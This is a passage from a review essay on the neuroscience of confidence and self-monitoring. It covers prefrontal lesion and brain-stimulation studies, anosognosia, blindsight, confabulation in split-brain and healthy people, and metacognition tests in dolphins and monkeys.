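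Fleming and colleagues suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex might represent confidence explicitly, or might keep a person's standards for each rating stable. If someone calls the same strength of evidence "fairly sure" on one trial and "a guess" ten minutes later, their ratings become less informative even though the evidence is intact. Damage to either function would act like noise in the readout of the decision.

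The contrast between perception and memory is a single dissociation. Healthy people also had lower metacognitive efficiency with dots than with words, so rating confidence in the dot task may be harder and more easily disrupted. Fleming and colleagues consider this unlikely because both tasks involved a two-way choice followed by a rating, and because meta-d′/d′ corrects for performance. But it doesn't correct for how hard it is to rate confidence in an answer. The tasks also used different stimuli, so a memory task with faces or shapes instead of words might have given a different result.

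### Preserved confidence after prefrontal surgery

By contrast, *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection* (Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues, 2018) reports normal metacognition in ten patients who had had surgery for diffuse low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. In nine, surgeons had removed the whole anterior prefrontal cortex on the right. The tenth, known as PR, had lost about 200 cubic centimetres of prefrontal tissue from both sides, including both anterior regions. According to a summary in Science Trends, *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients After A Unilateral Or Bilateral Anterior Prefrontal Resection*, the patients made perceptual decisions and rated their confidence in each, and all ten scored in the normal range. They also returned to their usual work and social lives.

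A brain with a slow-growing tumour has years to move functions elsewhere before surgery, unlike one damaged suddenly by a stroke. This could explain why PR did so well, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between the two studies. Fleming and colleagues' patients had also had surgery for tumours or epilepsy, and epilepsy can affect a brain for years beforehand too. Their damage was mostly on the right, as it was in nine of the French patients. Slow growth would explain the difference only if the American patients' tumours had grown faster or their brains had reorganised less.

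The French team's surgery may have spared pathways that other lesions cut. Its surgeon, Hugues Duffau, is known for operating on awake patients and using electrical stimulation to find pathways that must be spared. In 2021, Ng, Herbet, Duffau and colleagues studied moments when such stimulation disrupted a task and the patient failed to notice or remember the problem. The sites where this happened were mostly along pathways involved in word meaning, and the stimulation had probably disconnected a long tract that links the frontal lobe with the back of the brain. Removing cortex while leaving such tracts intact might therefore harm self-monitoring less than a smaller lesion that cuts them. No one has tested this by comparing metacognitive efficiency in the two kinds of patient.

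A score in the normal range is also weak evidence that a patient is unimpaired. In the American study, the healthy group's perceptual efficiency averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.32. If "normal" means within two standard deviations of the average, it runs from 0.24 to 1.52, which includes the prefrontal patients' average of 0.46, about half the healthy average. PR could therefore have lost half of his original efficiency and still scored in the normal range. Rahnev's finding that scores vary considerably from day to day makes any single patient's score even harder to interpret.

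A group comparison is more sensitive. With nine patients and 19 healthy people, it would detect an impairment as large as the one in the American study about nine times in ten. But small studies that first report an effect tend to overestimate it, and if the true effect were half as large, the comparison would detect it only about a third of the time. The French results are good evidence that people can live and make decisions well without this region, but weaker evidence that their confidence remains as accurate.

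### Being too sure is a different problem

Brain damage can also change how confident people are without changing how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. Garcia-Cordero, Sedeño and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit and implicit monitoring in neurodegeneration and stroke*, studied 18 patients with strokes in the frontal lobe and insula. Participants picked the largest of nine circles. On some trials they then rated their confidence. On others they chose between taking one point for certain and betting on their answer, which won them three points if they were right and lost them three if they were wrong.

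The patients' average confidence was normal, but they bet more often than healthy people. Garcia-Cordero and colleagues conclude that the patients had trouble turning self-knowledge into action. However, a bet is worth more than the certain point whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds:

3p − 3(1 − p) > 1, so p > 2/3

The task was designed to keep accuracy near 75%. At that level, someone who always bet would earn an average of 1.5 points per trial. Betting often was therefore reasonable for someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones, and it could also reflect a taste for risk. Neither average confidence nor the number of bets measures how well the patients could tell the difference.

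Fleming and colleagues cite a study in which parietal lobe damage altered patients' confidence in their memories but left their memory performance intact. Here too, a general drop in confidence would be enough to produce the finding, so the finding does not show that the patients were worse at telling accurate memories from inaccurate ones.

### The dispute over magnetic stimulation

In 2010, Rounis and colleagues tried to impair confidence temporarily in 20 healthy people. They used theta-burst stimulation, a form of transcranial magnetic stimulation that delivers pulses in rapid groups of three and can dampen cortical activity for some minutes. A square and a diamond appeared side by side for 33 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that made them hard to see. Participants said which shape was on which side and whether the display had looked relatively clear or unclear. The computer adjusted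 the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. Compared with sham stimulation, stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides lowered meta-d′ by about 0.4 relative to d′.

In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (2017), Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues made two attempts to replicate this, using the original software with some corrections. As a control, they stimulated the top of the head instead of using a sham. Prefrontal stimulation can make the face twitch and hurt slightly, so the original participants could probably tell which session was real, which might have affected their ratings.

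In the first experiment, 90 volunteers received stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex, both areas on one side, or the top of the head. After exclusions, 53 remained, and no group showed an impairment. In the second experiment, 27 people received prefrontal stimulation. Of the 17 with usable data, three became worse and four became better by at least the original average effect. Bor and colleagues combined the prefrontal data from both experiments and found them about three times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if the original finding was correct.

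Much of the argument since then has been about the excluded participants. Bor and colleagues removed anyone with a hit rate or false-alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, for either the decision or the confidence rating. Signal detection measures rely on the function z, which becomes very steep near 0 and 1. Raising a hit rate from 50% to 52% changes z by 0.05, but raising it from 97% to 99% changes z by 0.45. A few trials can therefore greatly change the meta-d′ of someone who almost always reports confidence. The exclusion rule would have left only seven of the original 20 participants. When Bor and colleagues put their own excluded participants back in, one comparison became significant, mainly because confidence became more accurate in the control group.

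In 2018, Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied that excluding those participants was unnecessary. In their simulations, keeping them did not produce more false positives. They argued that the full data from the first experiment replicated the original result.

In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) replied that researchers should exclude a score that no longer measures metacognition, whatever the effect on false positives. They also pointed out that the supposed replication depended on one way of calculating meta-d′. Two other methods gave p-values of about 0.65 and a nonparametric test gave 0.19, so there is good reason not to call it a replication.

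But the failed replications are not strong evidence against an effect either. Ruby and colleagues estimated that the original study had a 31% chance of detecting the effect, and that the later experiments had chances of 41% and 31% after exclusions. If those figures are right, there was about a 41% chance that both later experiments would miss a real effect (0.59 × 0.69). The original study found an effect despite being more likely than not to miss it, so its estimate of 0.4 is probably too large. Bor and colleagues agree that both sides' studies were underpowered.

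### Faces and illusory shapes

Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, used brain scans to aim the stimulation, which neither Rounis nor Bor did. Without scans, the same distance on two people's scalps can correspond to different parts of the cortex. They stimulated a region in the middle of the left outer prefrontal cortex in one session and, as a control, the touch area of the cortex in another. Participants saw each face for about 17 milliseconds and judged either its orientation (upright or upside down) or its expression (happy or fearful). They then rated how clearly they had seen it.

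In the orientation task, prefrontal stimulation left accuracy unchanged but made the visibility ratings less informative. Participants tended to give their errors higher visibility ratings. For faces that were just visible enough to judge, the drop was significant for the type 2 area (p = 0.027) and for meta-d′ (p = 0.046), but not for meta-d′ minus d′, which corrects for performance (p = 0.094). Across all six contrast levels, the effect on the corrected measure depended on contrast (p = 0.005), with impairment only at intermediate levels.

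Stimulation had no detectable effect on ratings in the emotion task. This doesn't prove that confidence about emotion depends on other regions, because results can be significant in one task and not in another even when the true effects are similar. A direct comparison of the two tasks was significant for only one of the measures (p = 0.034), and Lapate and colleagues urge caution.

Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, retested the original shapes and again found no effect. They also tested illusory figures, in which people see edges that aren't drawn. With these figures, stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lowered metacognitive efficiency, but stimulating the parietal cortex did not. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex helps create the expectations on which such judgments depend. This is plausible, but they proposed it after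 finding an effect in only one of the two tasks.

Some experiments have even found that stimulating the prefrontal cortex improves metacognition. In 2016, Rahnev and another group of colleagues found this after stimulating the anterior prefrontal cortex and a part of the dorsolateral region further forward than the one Lapate and colleagues targeted. A later experiment by the same laboratory found it again after anterior stimulation. If the region adds noise as it turns evidence into a confidence rating, suppressing it might remove some of that noise. This would be hard to reconcile with the results from Fleming and colleagues' patients, though, unless other regions take over more easily from a briefly suppressed area than from a missing one.

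Weak electric currents applied through the scalp have also affected confidence. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias but not mentalising*, found that current over the upper inner prefrontal cortex made people less confident without changing their accuracy or speed. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2025), current over the underside of the frontal lobes made people more confident but their confidence less informative. Because such currents spread widely, these experiments are better evidence that confidence and accuracy can vary separately than that a particular spot controls either.

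### Actions and future decisions

Confidence also depends on areas that prepare movements. In 2015, Fleming and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disturb the premotor cortex, which lies just behind the prefrontal cortex, while people made visual judgments. When the pulses disturbed the area representing the response a person had not chosen, the person was less confident in correct answers but just as accurate. This happened whether the pulse came before or after the response. Since a pulse after the response cannot affect the decision, at least part of confidence must form later. The result fits the second-order model's idea that information about one's own action contributes to confidence.

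People also need to judge their abilities before they act, such as when deciding whether to drive a new route without a map. In *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, Miyamoto, Trudel and colleagues (2021) offered people a choice between two clouds of moving dots. One cloud was hard to judge, but a correct answer always earned a reward. The other was easy, but a correct answer earned a reward only some of the time, and the number of dots showed the probability. Someone with a 75% chance of judging the hard cloud correctly should choose it over an easy cloud that is rewarded 60% of the time, but not over one that is rewarded 90% of the time.

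Activity in many frontal and parietal areas reflected both kinds of probability, but the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex seemed to specialise in people's chances of performing the task correctly. After stimulation of this area, participants took on judgments they were likely to get wrong. This extends the role of the lateral prefrontal cortex to decisions people have not yet made, but it doesn't show that the same circuit rates answers after people give them.

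### Silencing and removing prefrontal areas in monkeys

Researchers can target brain areas much more precisely in monkeys. In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues trained monkeys to say whether they had seen a picture earlier and then to bet on their answer. The researchers used brain scans to find two areas linked to the quality of the bets, then temporarily silenced each one. Silencing area 9, in the upper prefrontal cortex, made bets about older memories less accurate. Silencing part of area 6, further back among the areas that prepare movements, had the same effect on bets about recent memories. The monkeys still recognised the pictures as well as before.

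The next year, in *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience*, Miyamoto's group silenced area 10. The monkeys could still identify pictures they had never seen, but their bets on those answers became less accurate. Silencing any of the three areas thus affected confidence in memory but not memory itself. The contrast between areas 9 and 6 is a double dissociation, so the results are hard to explain by one kind of bet being more difficult. Because silencing takes effect quickly, the brain also has little time to reorganise.

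Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques*, studied the effects of permanent prefrontal damage. Three monkeys had lost the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, three had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, and seven had had no surgery. Each monkey touched a red cross on a screen and, after a delay, had to choose which of two crosses was in the same position. The delay varied from 1 to 16 seconds in one version of the task, and the distance between the two crosses varied from 5 to 23 centimetres in the other.

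The researchers counted fast responses as confident and slow ones as unsure, because the monkeys never placed a bet or gave a rating. By this measure, the monkeys with dorsolateral damage had lower metacognitive efficiency than the healthy ones when the distance varied (p = 0.034), but not when the delay varied. Their memory was not significantly worse in either version. The monkeys with orbitofrontal damage showed no impairment.

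The evidence for such a selective impairment is rather weak. A direct test of whether the damage affected one version more than the other was not significant (p = 0.08). Kwok and colleagues also compared each monkey's score with scores calculated after randomly shuffling the fast and slow responses from the same trials. In the version with varying distances, only two of the six healthy monkeys that completed it scored above 95% of their shuffled results, and one monkey with dorsolateral damage scored higher than two of the healthy ones. Response speed also depends on attention and motivation, so the damage may have changed what speed reflects rather than the monkeys' knowledge of their own memory.

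### How much depends on one region

These studies are reasonable evidence that the outer and anterior prefrontal cortex help make confidence accurate. The patient studies, the face experiment and the work on monkeys with silenced brain regions have different weaknesses, but in each case confidence became less informative while performance held up. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) cites magnetic stimulation as causal evidence for this role. The stimulation evidence alone is too weak for that claim, because three attempts to reproduce the effect with the original shapes failed and several results went in the opposite direction.

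These findings don't show that any one prefrontal area is necessary for confidence in general. Fleming and colleagues' patients kept about half of the normal efficiency on the dot task and all of it on the word task. Their damage was incomplete, so the remaining tissue might explain what they kept. That can't explain PR's normal score, because he had lost the anterior region on both sides. His case counts against the claim that accurate confidence needs this tissue, although his score would have to be measured precisely to rule out a partial loss.

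Confidence in different kinds of judgment probably depends on partly different circuits, but the division is not simply prefrontal cortex for perception and parietal cortex for memory, since silencing prefrontal areas in monkeys impaired their confidence judgments about memory. The patients' confidence judgments about words may have stayed intact because of which part of the prefrontal cortex they had lost, the kind of memory the task tested, or recovery since surgery. The prefrontal cortex's connections to other areas could explain much of the pattern. Areas that process locations connect strongly to its upper part, and areas that identify objects connect more to its lower part, so each part may help judge the kinds of information it receives.

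Time alone does not guarantee recovery. The patients of Fleming and colleagues were on average more than two years past surgery, and the monkeys of Kwok and colleagues nearly two. Slow tumour growth may help because other regions can start to take over while the original one still works. Researchers could test this by measuring efficiency in the same glioma patients before surgery, within days of it and several months later, with several hundred trials each time. A drop followed by recovery would be direct evidence of compensation. If efficiency never dropped, either the tumour had already caused other regions to take over the function or the original region was never needed. Studying patients with sudden strokes in the same place could help distinguish between these explanations.

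## Failures to notice one's own deficits and reasons

After prefrontal damage, people may be less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Other kinds of brain damage leave people unaware of something far more obvious, such as a paralysed arm, even though much of the rest of their mind still works and they can hold a sensible conversation about other things.

### Denying a paralysed arm

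A stroke in the right hemisphere can paralyse the left side of the body (hemiplegia). Some patients then insist that they can still raise the left arm, walk or climb stairs. Doctors call this anosognosia for hemiplegia. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) describes patients who claim to have moved an arm that stayed still. In the standard interview, patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis in answer to a general question and 3 if they deny it even after a demonstration.

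Estimates of how many people have the condition after right-hemisphere damage range from 15% to 54%, depending on the test. It usually fades within weeks. Interviews may miss cases after left-hemisphere damage, because that damage often affects language. When researchers used drawings of everyday actions instead, 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of the condition.

The lack of awareness can be oddly specific. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, notes that a patient with several disabilities may be unaware of one and fully aware of the others. Some patients deny the paralysis but stay in bed, while others admit it and try to walk. General confusion would not produce such patterns. (A milder unawareness of movement problems may also occur in cerebellar disease.)

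Gainotti favours the view that these patients deny the paralysis partly because they cannot bear the distress of knowing about it. One patient whose awareness improved after he watched videos of himself became so upset that he tried to avoid further sessions. But doctors can produce anosognosia within minutes by injecting a barbiturate into an artery that supplies one hemisphere, as they sometimes do before epilepsy surgery. Those patients have little reason to deny a paralysis that will soon wear off, so the wish to avoid distress is unlikely to be the whole cause.

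### When no mismatch registers

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* gives the most developed explanation, which uses the forward model. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain uses a copy of the command, called an efference copy, to predict how the movement will feel. The sense of having moved comes mainly from this prediction, which is why healthy people often fail to notice small corrections they make while reaching. The brain then compares the prediction with feedback from the arm, and a large mismatch corrects the person's awareness. A paralysed patient should therefore expect to feel the arm rise, notice that it hasn't risen, and realise that something is wrong.

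Researchers disagree about which step fails in anosognosia:

| | Does the brain predict a movement? | Does feedback arrive? | Does the comparison work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of the paralysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anosognosia (Heilman) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anosognosia (Frith and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anosognosia (Berti and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |

In Heilman's version, the patient never forms an intention to move, so the lack of movement does not conflict with any intention. Findings from one patient supported this. When he tried to squeeze with his weak hand, his chest muscles did not contract on either side, whereas other people's did. But he could still squeeze a little, so he was not fully paralysed. In a patient with complete paralysis, the neck muscle on the paralysed side did contract when she tried to reach.

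A drawing task gives more direct evidence that the intention survives. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to bulge into ovals. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* (Garbarini and Pia, 2013) reports that the same thing happened when patients with anosognosia tried to draw circles with the paralysed hand and drew lines with the good one. It did not happen in paralysed patients who knew about their condition. The patients with anosognosia must have planned to move the paralysed hand, because a merely verbal denial of paralysis could not have disturbed the other hand.

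The intention also seems to create the false report. Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, placed a rubber hand where patients would take it for their own left hand. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that the motionless hand had moved if they had intended to move it than if they expected the experimenter to move it. Patients without anosognosia did not make this mistake. Each group had only four people, and even a perfect separation between groups that small would occur by chance about once in 70 times, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The design does rule out neglect of the left side of space as an explanation, because the patients could see that the hand was still when they had not tried to move it.

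Neither of the remaining versions, in which feedback or the comparison fails, fully explains the condition. A comparison made during a movement cannot explain why patients fail to learn from falling over, or why their answers depend on the wording of the question. For example, some patients who overrate their own ability to walk answer more accurately when asked how well the examiner would walk in the same state.

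### Damage to several networks

Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, looked for the damage behind these failures in 174 people with right-hemisphere strokes. All had severe weakness or paralysis of the left arm, but 95 had anosognosia and 79 did not. The researchers traced each patient's lesion and used a white matter map to estimate which long-range connections the lesion had probably cut.

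Anosognosia was associated with disconnection in three networks: one that links areas that prepare movements, one in the limbic system, which is important for emotion and memory, and one that directs attention to important events. For each of the four tracts involved, the data were at least 180 times as likely under a model that included its disconnection as under a model with only the patients' clinical and personal details. Adding only damage to the insula improved the model very little. The best model combined disconnection of all four tracts with damage to grey matter, and no single network was enough to explain the condition.

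Pacella and colleagues conclude that awareness of movement requires a person to monitor the movement, treat its failure as important and revise an old belief about the body. This could explain why patients don't learn from their falls. However, the researchers used the same patients to find the relevant tracts and to test them, which tends to make the evidence look stronger than it is. They also inferred the disconnections from lesions, mostly on CT scans, and did not measure the tracts directly. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020) note in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* that two studies using this kind of method had found damage to several long-range pathways.

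Patients with anosognosia had somewhat larger lesions on average (about 134,000 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, compared with 113,000 in the other patients), but lesion size varied enormously within both groups. The analysis adjusted for lesion size, so it mattered which connections a stroke cut, not only how much tissue it destroyed.

### Blindsight

People with blindsight can often correctly guess where a light is or which way it is moving in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing. Webb and colleagues, who imitated the condition by damaging an artificial network, describe it as fairly normal d′ (how well someone tells stimuli apart) with very low meta-d′ (how well their confidence tracks their accuracy). Most patients call their answers guesses. One patient, GY, sometimes expressed high confidence, but his confidence poorly predicted whether he was right.

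*Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* used bets instead of ratings. As Persaud (2009) explains in *Post-decision wagering*, a person makes a decision and then bets on it, winning the stake if the decision was right and losing it if not. Someone who is right 70% of the time gains an average of 40 cents per dollar staked, so they should always bet as much as possible. GY was right about 70% of the time but bet high after fewer than half of his correct answers. He could have won more by relying on what his visual system detected, though he may simply have disliked losing money.

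Blindsight is less clear-cut than this suggests. According to *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, GY's bias towards answering "no" disappeared when he could say he was guessing instead of having to say he saw nothing. *The nature of blindsight* reports that another patient, GR, appeared to have no awareness on one response scale and some awareness on another. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* describes a patient who bet as much on answers in the blind field as on those in the intact one. In *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke*, stroke patients who performed better also tended to report more awareness, so most of them probably did not have classic blindsight.

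Some reports of seeing nothing may thus come from a strict criterion for saying "I saw it". But a strict criterion alone would not stop confidence from indicating whether an answer was correct. GY's confidence ratings are therefore still better evidence than such reports that the information guiding his answers did not reach his judgments about them.

Conversely, people's confidence can track their accuracy even when they perform at chance. Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014), in *Blind Insight*, had 450 people judge whether items followed a set of hidden rules. They used some of each person's answers to pick out people who performed at chance, then analysed those people's remaining answers. Accuracy was still no better than chance, but people were more confident when they were right. On Fleming and Lau's account, someone at chance should have no metacognitive sensitivity. Their confidence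 must have drawn on information that their decisions did not use.

### A self-aware patient without the supposed centre

If self-awareness had a single centre, the insula would be a leading candidate. Klein and colleagues link its front part to noticing errors and its back part to anosognosia. Other candidates are the anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of a man known as R. In 1980, a brain infection destroyed about 90% of his insula, about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and much of his medial prefrontal cortex, and left him with severe amnesia.

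R wiped off a mark that a researcher had secretly put on his nose as soon as he saw it in a mirror. He was shown 32 photographs on two separate days and always knew whether he was in them. In another test, he moved a box on a screen, but the computer sometimes took over. He judged how much control he'd had as accurately as healthy people did. He also described himself as a normal person with a bad memory.

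These results are strong evidence against the idea that all self-awareness depends on any of these regions. But nobody tested how well R noticed errors or how closely his confidence tracked his accuracy, so the results don't show that his self-monitoring was normal in every respect. He had also had about three decades to adapt.

R did fail to notice that he had lost his sense of smell, and he insisted that it worked well. Blindfolded, he couldn't identify a lemon held under his nose. Once the blindfold came off, he said he could smell it, and when the researchers asked why he had failed before, he suggested that sight makes things easier. Philippi and colleagues point out that a person with a bad cold notices the loss of smell because the brain areas that process smells are intact but receive no input. In R, the infection may have destroyed the areas that would have registered the loss.

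He also had an outdated picture of his own personality. He rated himself as introverted, but his mother and sister rated him as more outgoing, which he had become since his illness. His self-description changed very little over a year, probably because he relied on old memories that amnesia prevented him from updating.

### Explanations from a divided brain

R's answer about the lemon is an example of confabulation, a sincere-sounding report about oneself that is not based on the state it describes. Some of the clearest examples come from "split-brain" patients, whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. The corpus callosum is the bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the two hemispheres. In these patients, the left hemisphere usually controls speech but receives only what appears on the right side of a display.

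In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, pointed to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere, which had not seen the snow, supplied this reason after seeing the left hand point to the shovel.

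Split-brain surgery comes closer than any stroke to testing what happens when a connection is cut and both ends are left in place. But there are few split-brain patients, and years of epilepsy may have changed their brains before surgery. The separation also isn't always complete. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could say whether and where something had appeared on either side of their visual field, although they could not compare objects across the two sides.

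### Reasons given by healthy people

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that healthy people also lack direct access to many causes of their behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They credited their choice to features such as the knit or feel. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

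In another study, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They usually explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who only heard about a situation often guessed the same causes as the people who had been in it. They concluded that people explain their own behaviour with the same common-sense theories they apply to anyone else, and that when those explanations are right, it is often because the theory happens to be right.

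Critics replied that this conclusion was far too broad. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller noted that many of the effects showed up only in comparisons between groups. Someone who says "Tide" cannot know what they would have said after memorising different words, so it is unfair to expect them to report the difference. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on thoughts that pass through their attention, particularly if they describe them at the time, whereas asking people why they did something invites them to theorise.

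Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a more specific objection to the stockings study in 2014. Suppose shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and kept switching to the latest one if it seemed at least as good. Position would then affect the choice only by determining which pair they judged last. A shopper who said "this one felt softer" might be accurately reporting the impression that led to the choice. Because of this possibility, the study shows ignorance of a remote cause more clearly than ignorance of one's own thinking.

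A later experiment avoids some of these problems by asking people to explain a choice they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. The rate was no higher than about 26% even when the researchers counted people who said afterwards that they had suspected something.

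Many participants then justified a face they hadn't chosen, sometimes by citing features that the one they had chosen lacked. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers found no clear differences between explanations of switched choices and explanations of real ones in how emotional, detailed or certain they were.

Some people may have forgotten a face they saw for only a few seconds, or been too polite to object. The choices were also trivial, and people might notice more often if they cared about the outcome. The experiment shows that a listener could not easily tell explanations of genuine choices from explanations of choices people hadn't made, but it doesn't show that explanations of genuine choices are usually wrong.

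### Why a large brain does not prevent it

People might be expected to say "I don't know" when they lack information about their own state. Simple arithmetic shows why they may not. Suppose a person's arm has obeyed 999 of every 1,000 commands. Suppose also that feedback signals "no movement" on 99% of occasions when the arm stays still and on only 0.01% of those when it moves. After such a signal, the probability that the arm stayed still is:

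(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

The person should conclude that the arm didn't move, but if brain damage blocks the feedback signal, they have only past experience to go on and remain 99.9% sure that it did. The figure is invented, but the example shows how a missing signal can produce a confident report. To become suspicious, the person would need other evidence, such as the sight of the arm or a signal that the feedback had stopped, and brain damage may block that too.

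The same process could account for the other cases. The parts of the brain that produce speech can combine memories, expectations and whatever the person can see into a plausible answer, whether or not the relevant internal signal reaches them. A fluent answer is therefore no evidence that the speaker has access to the state being described.

More neurons would not fix this failure unless they carried the missing information. A split-brain patient keeps nearly all the neurons of the cerebral cortex, yet P.S. could not give the snow as his reason for choosing the shovel. A larger speaking hemisphere might have let him invent a better story, just as people who know more about human behaviour can give more convincing reasons for a choice. If greater size brought extra routes for the signal, it could help, but only because of those routes.

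People can also learn about their own deficits by observing themselves from the outside. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a woman with severe anosognosia who watched a video of herself failing to move her left arm and immediately and permanently accepted that it was paralysed. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* found that video feedback and practice at comparing intended with actual movements were among the more promising treatments. A patient who learns of her paralysis from a video gives the right answer by observing herself as a doctor would. To distinguish this from direct access to an internal state, in people or in language models that explain their own answers, researchers have to change that state while keeping everything visible from outside the same, and see whether the report changes too.

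## Error detection and confidence in other species

Animals cannot say how sure they are, so researchers infer their confidence from their behavior, which avoids the problem of confabulation. Other species are also useful because their brains vary in size and structure far more than human brains do. Birds have no layered cortex, a honeybee has about a million neurons, and an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

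### Tasks that replace a verbal report

In the most common design, the animal can decline a question and take a small, certain reward. If it answers, it gets a larger reward for being right and nothing for being wrong. Kiani and Shadlen's sure bet was a version of this design. In betting tasks, the animal always answers and then stakes a little or a lot on its answer. In waiting tasks, the reward for a right answer comes after an unpredictable delay, and an animal that expects to be right should wait longer before giving up. Some researchers let the animal look again before it chooses, for example by bending down to see which tube holds food. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, notes that this method needs little training, whereas declining takes a lot. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they decline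 strategically.

In a hypothetical experiment, three animals with identical memory abilities have to remember which of two pictures they saw. A right answer earns 10 drops of juice, and declining to answer earns 7. On easy trials, each animal is right 95% of the time. On half of the hard trials, it remembers well and is right 90% of the time. On the other half, it remembers nothing and guesses, so its overall accuracy on hard trials is 70%. Each animal gets 100 easy and 100 hard trials on which it may decline, plus others on which it must answer.

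| | Declines at random | Avoids whatever looks hard | Follows its own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trials declined | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard trials declined | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| Right on hard trials when forced to answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right on hard trials it chose to answer | 70% | 70% | 83% |

The animal that follows its own memory declines 40 of the 50 hard trials where its memory is gone, but only 5 of the 50 where its memory is good. It earns about 770 drops from the hard trials, while the other two animals earn about 700. Declining hard trials more often is therefore not enough to show self-monitoring. Higher accuracy on chosen trials than on forced trials of the same difficulty is better evidence. Difficulty has to be matched because, if easy and hard trials were mixed, the animal that avoids whatever looks hard would score 86% on chosen trials and 82.5% on forced ones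 just by answering fewer hard questions.

### A dolphin and several monkeys

The first animal to do such a task was a bottlenosed dolphin called Natua, whom J. David Smith and colleagues tested in 1995. Natua touched one response for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, and a third response let him decline and move on to an easy trial (Smith et al., 2019). He declined mostly when the tone was only slightly below 2,100 Hz and he had trouble telling the difference. He also hesitated and wavered between the responses on those trials. Smith recalls in University at Buffalo's *Evidence Points to Conscious 'Metacognition' in Some Nonhuman Animals* (2009) that when Natua was certain, he swam so fast that his bow wave soaked the electronics.

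Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* reports that the longer Natua wavered, the more likely he was to decline. This looks like doubt, but it doesn't show what he was responding to. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that wavering is a movement anyone can see as well as something the animal can feel. Natua might have learned to decline whenever he noticed himself swimming back and forth. If so, he was judging himself from his behaviour, much as the paralysed woman learned about her arm from a video.

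In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, two rhesus monkeys each saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test or decline it for a less tasty food. The test pictures had not yet appeared, so nothing on the screen could show that the trial would be hard. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on trials where they had to take the test. Occasionally Hampton showed no picture at the start, and the monkeys then declined much more often.

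Macaques have also succeeded in tests that measure confidence through bets or waiting times. In 2007, Kornell, Son and Terrace taught two monkeys to bet on their perceptual judgments, and the monkeys then bet sensibly in a memory task with little further learning. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports waiting times from four macaques over 20 days. Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) was above zero in all four, for both memory and perception, which means only that the waiting times carried some information about which answers were right.

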